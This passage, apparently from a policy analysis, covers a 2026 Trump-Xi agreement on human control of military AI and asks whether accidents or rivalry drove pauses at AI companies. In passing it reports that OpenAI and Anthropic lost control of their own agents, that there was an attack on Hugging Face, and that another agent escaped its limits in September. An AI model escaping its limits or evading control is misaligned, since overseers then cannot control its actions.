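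Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement.

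The promise could matter because real human control might require China's armed forces to give up some speed. VOA quoted Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who said that they wanted to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies. But the leaders didn't define a "major" military action or publish any way to check compliance. The agreement also covers only how armies use AI and doesn't limit the power of the systems that companies build.

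Trump expressed support for both restraint and rivalry. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he said that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" and that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety. But he also repeated that whoever won the race would win everything. Three days before the summit, his administration had announced the new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad.

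It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. Summit accounts in The Straits Times, VOA and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describe what the leaders discussed but mention no session of the dialogue. IFP has recommended using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and to prepare verification methods. Those would be more useful to a future agreement than another general statement from the leaders.

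### Accidents and rivals

Accidents explain the pauses of 2026 much better than rivalry does. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down after losing control of their own agents, even though the release of K3, a Chinese model, had shaken markets only weeks earlier. If a strong Chinese model automatically made companies abandon restraint, K3 should have made these pauses less likely.

Rivalry probably affected how much restraint was possible. The companies limited themselves for only a few weeks at a time and kept the right to decide when to resume. Amodei would not consider a full stop while China continued, and Trump refused to slow down at all. Anthropic's February policy is the best evidence that restraint is fragile, though the company's closest competitors were American.

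The pauses are also weaker evidence against the effect of rivals than they first appear. OpenAI and Anthropic led the industry, so they could pause for a few weeks without giving up their lead. K3 had not overtaken their best models, so it challenged them less than a clearly leading Chinese model would have. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* described Moonshot and Z.ai as continuing to produce models while the Americans debated whether to slow down.

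Restraint prompted by accidents may not last. OpenAI resumed its largest training run less than seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and another agent escaped its limits in September. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise on AI security, expect Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause only after an accident that kills people. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty before such an accident and said that nobody yet had the technology to verify a Chinese pause with confidence.

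These cases do not show whether a surprise breakthrough would cause an agreement to collapse, because the two countries had no agreed limit on developing AI when K3 came out. Testing this would require a binding limit already in force and a rival's model that was better than the parties to the agreement expected.
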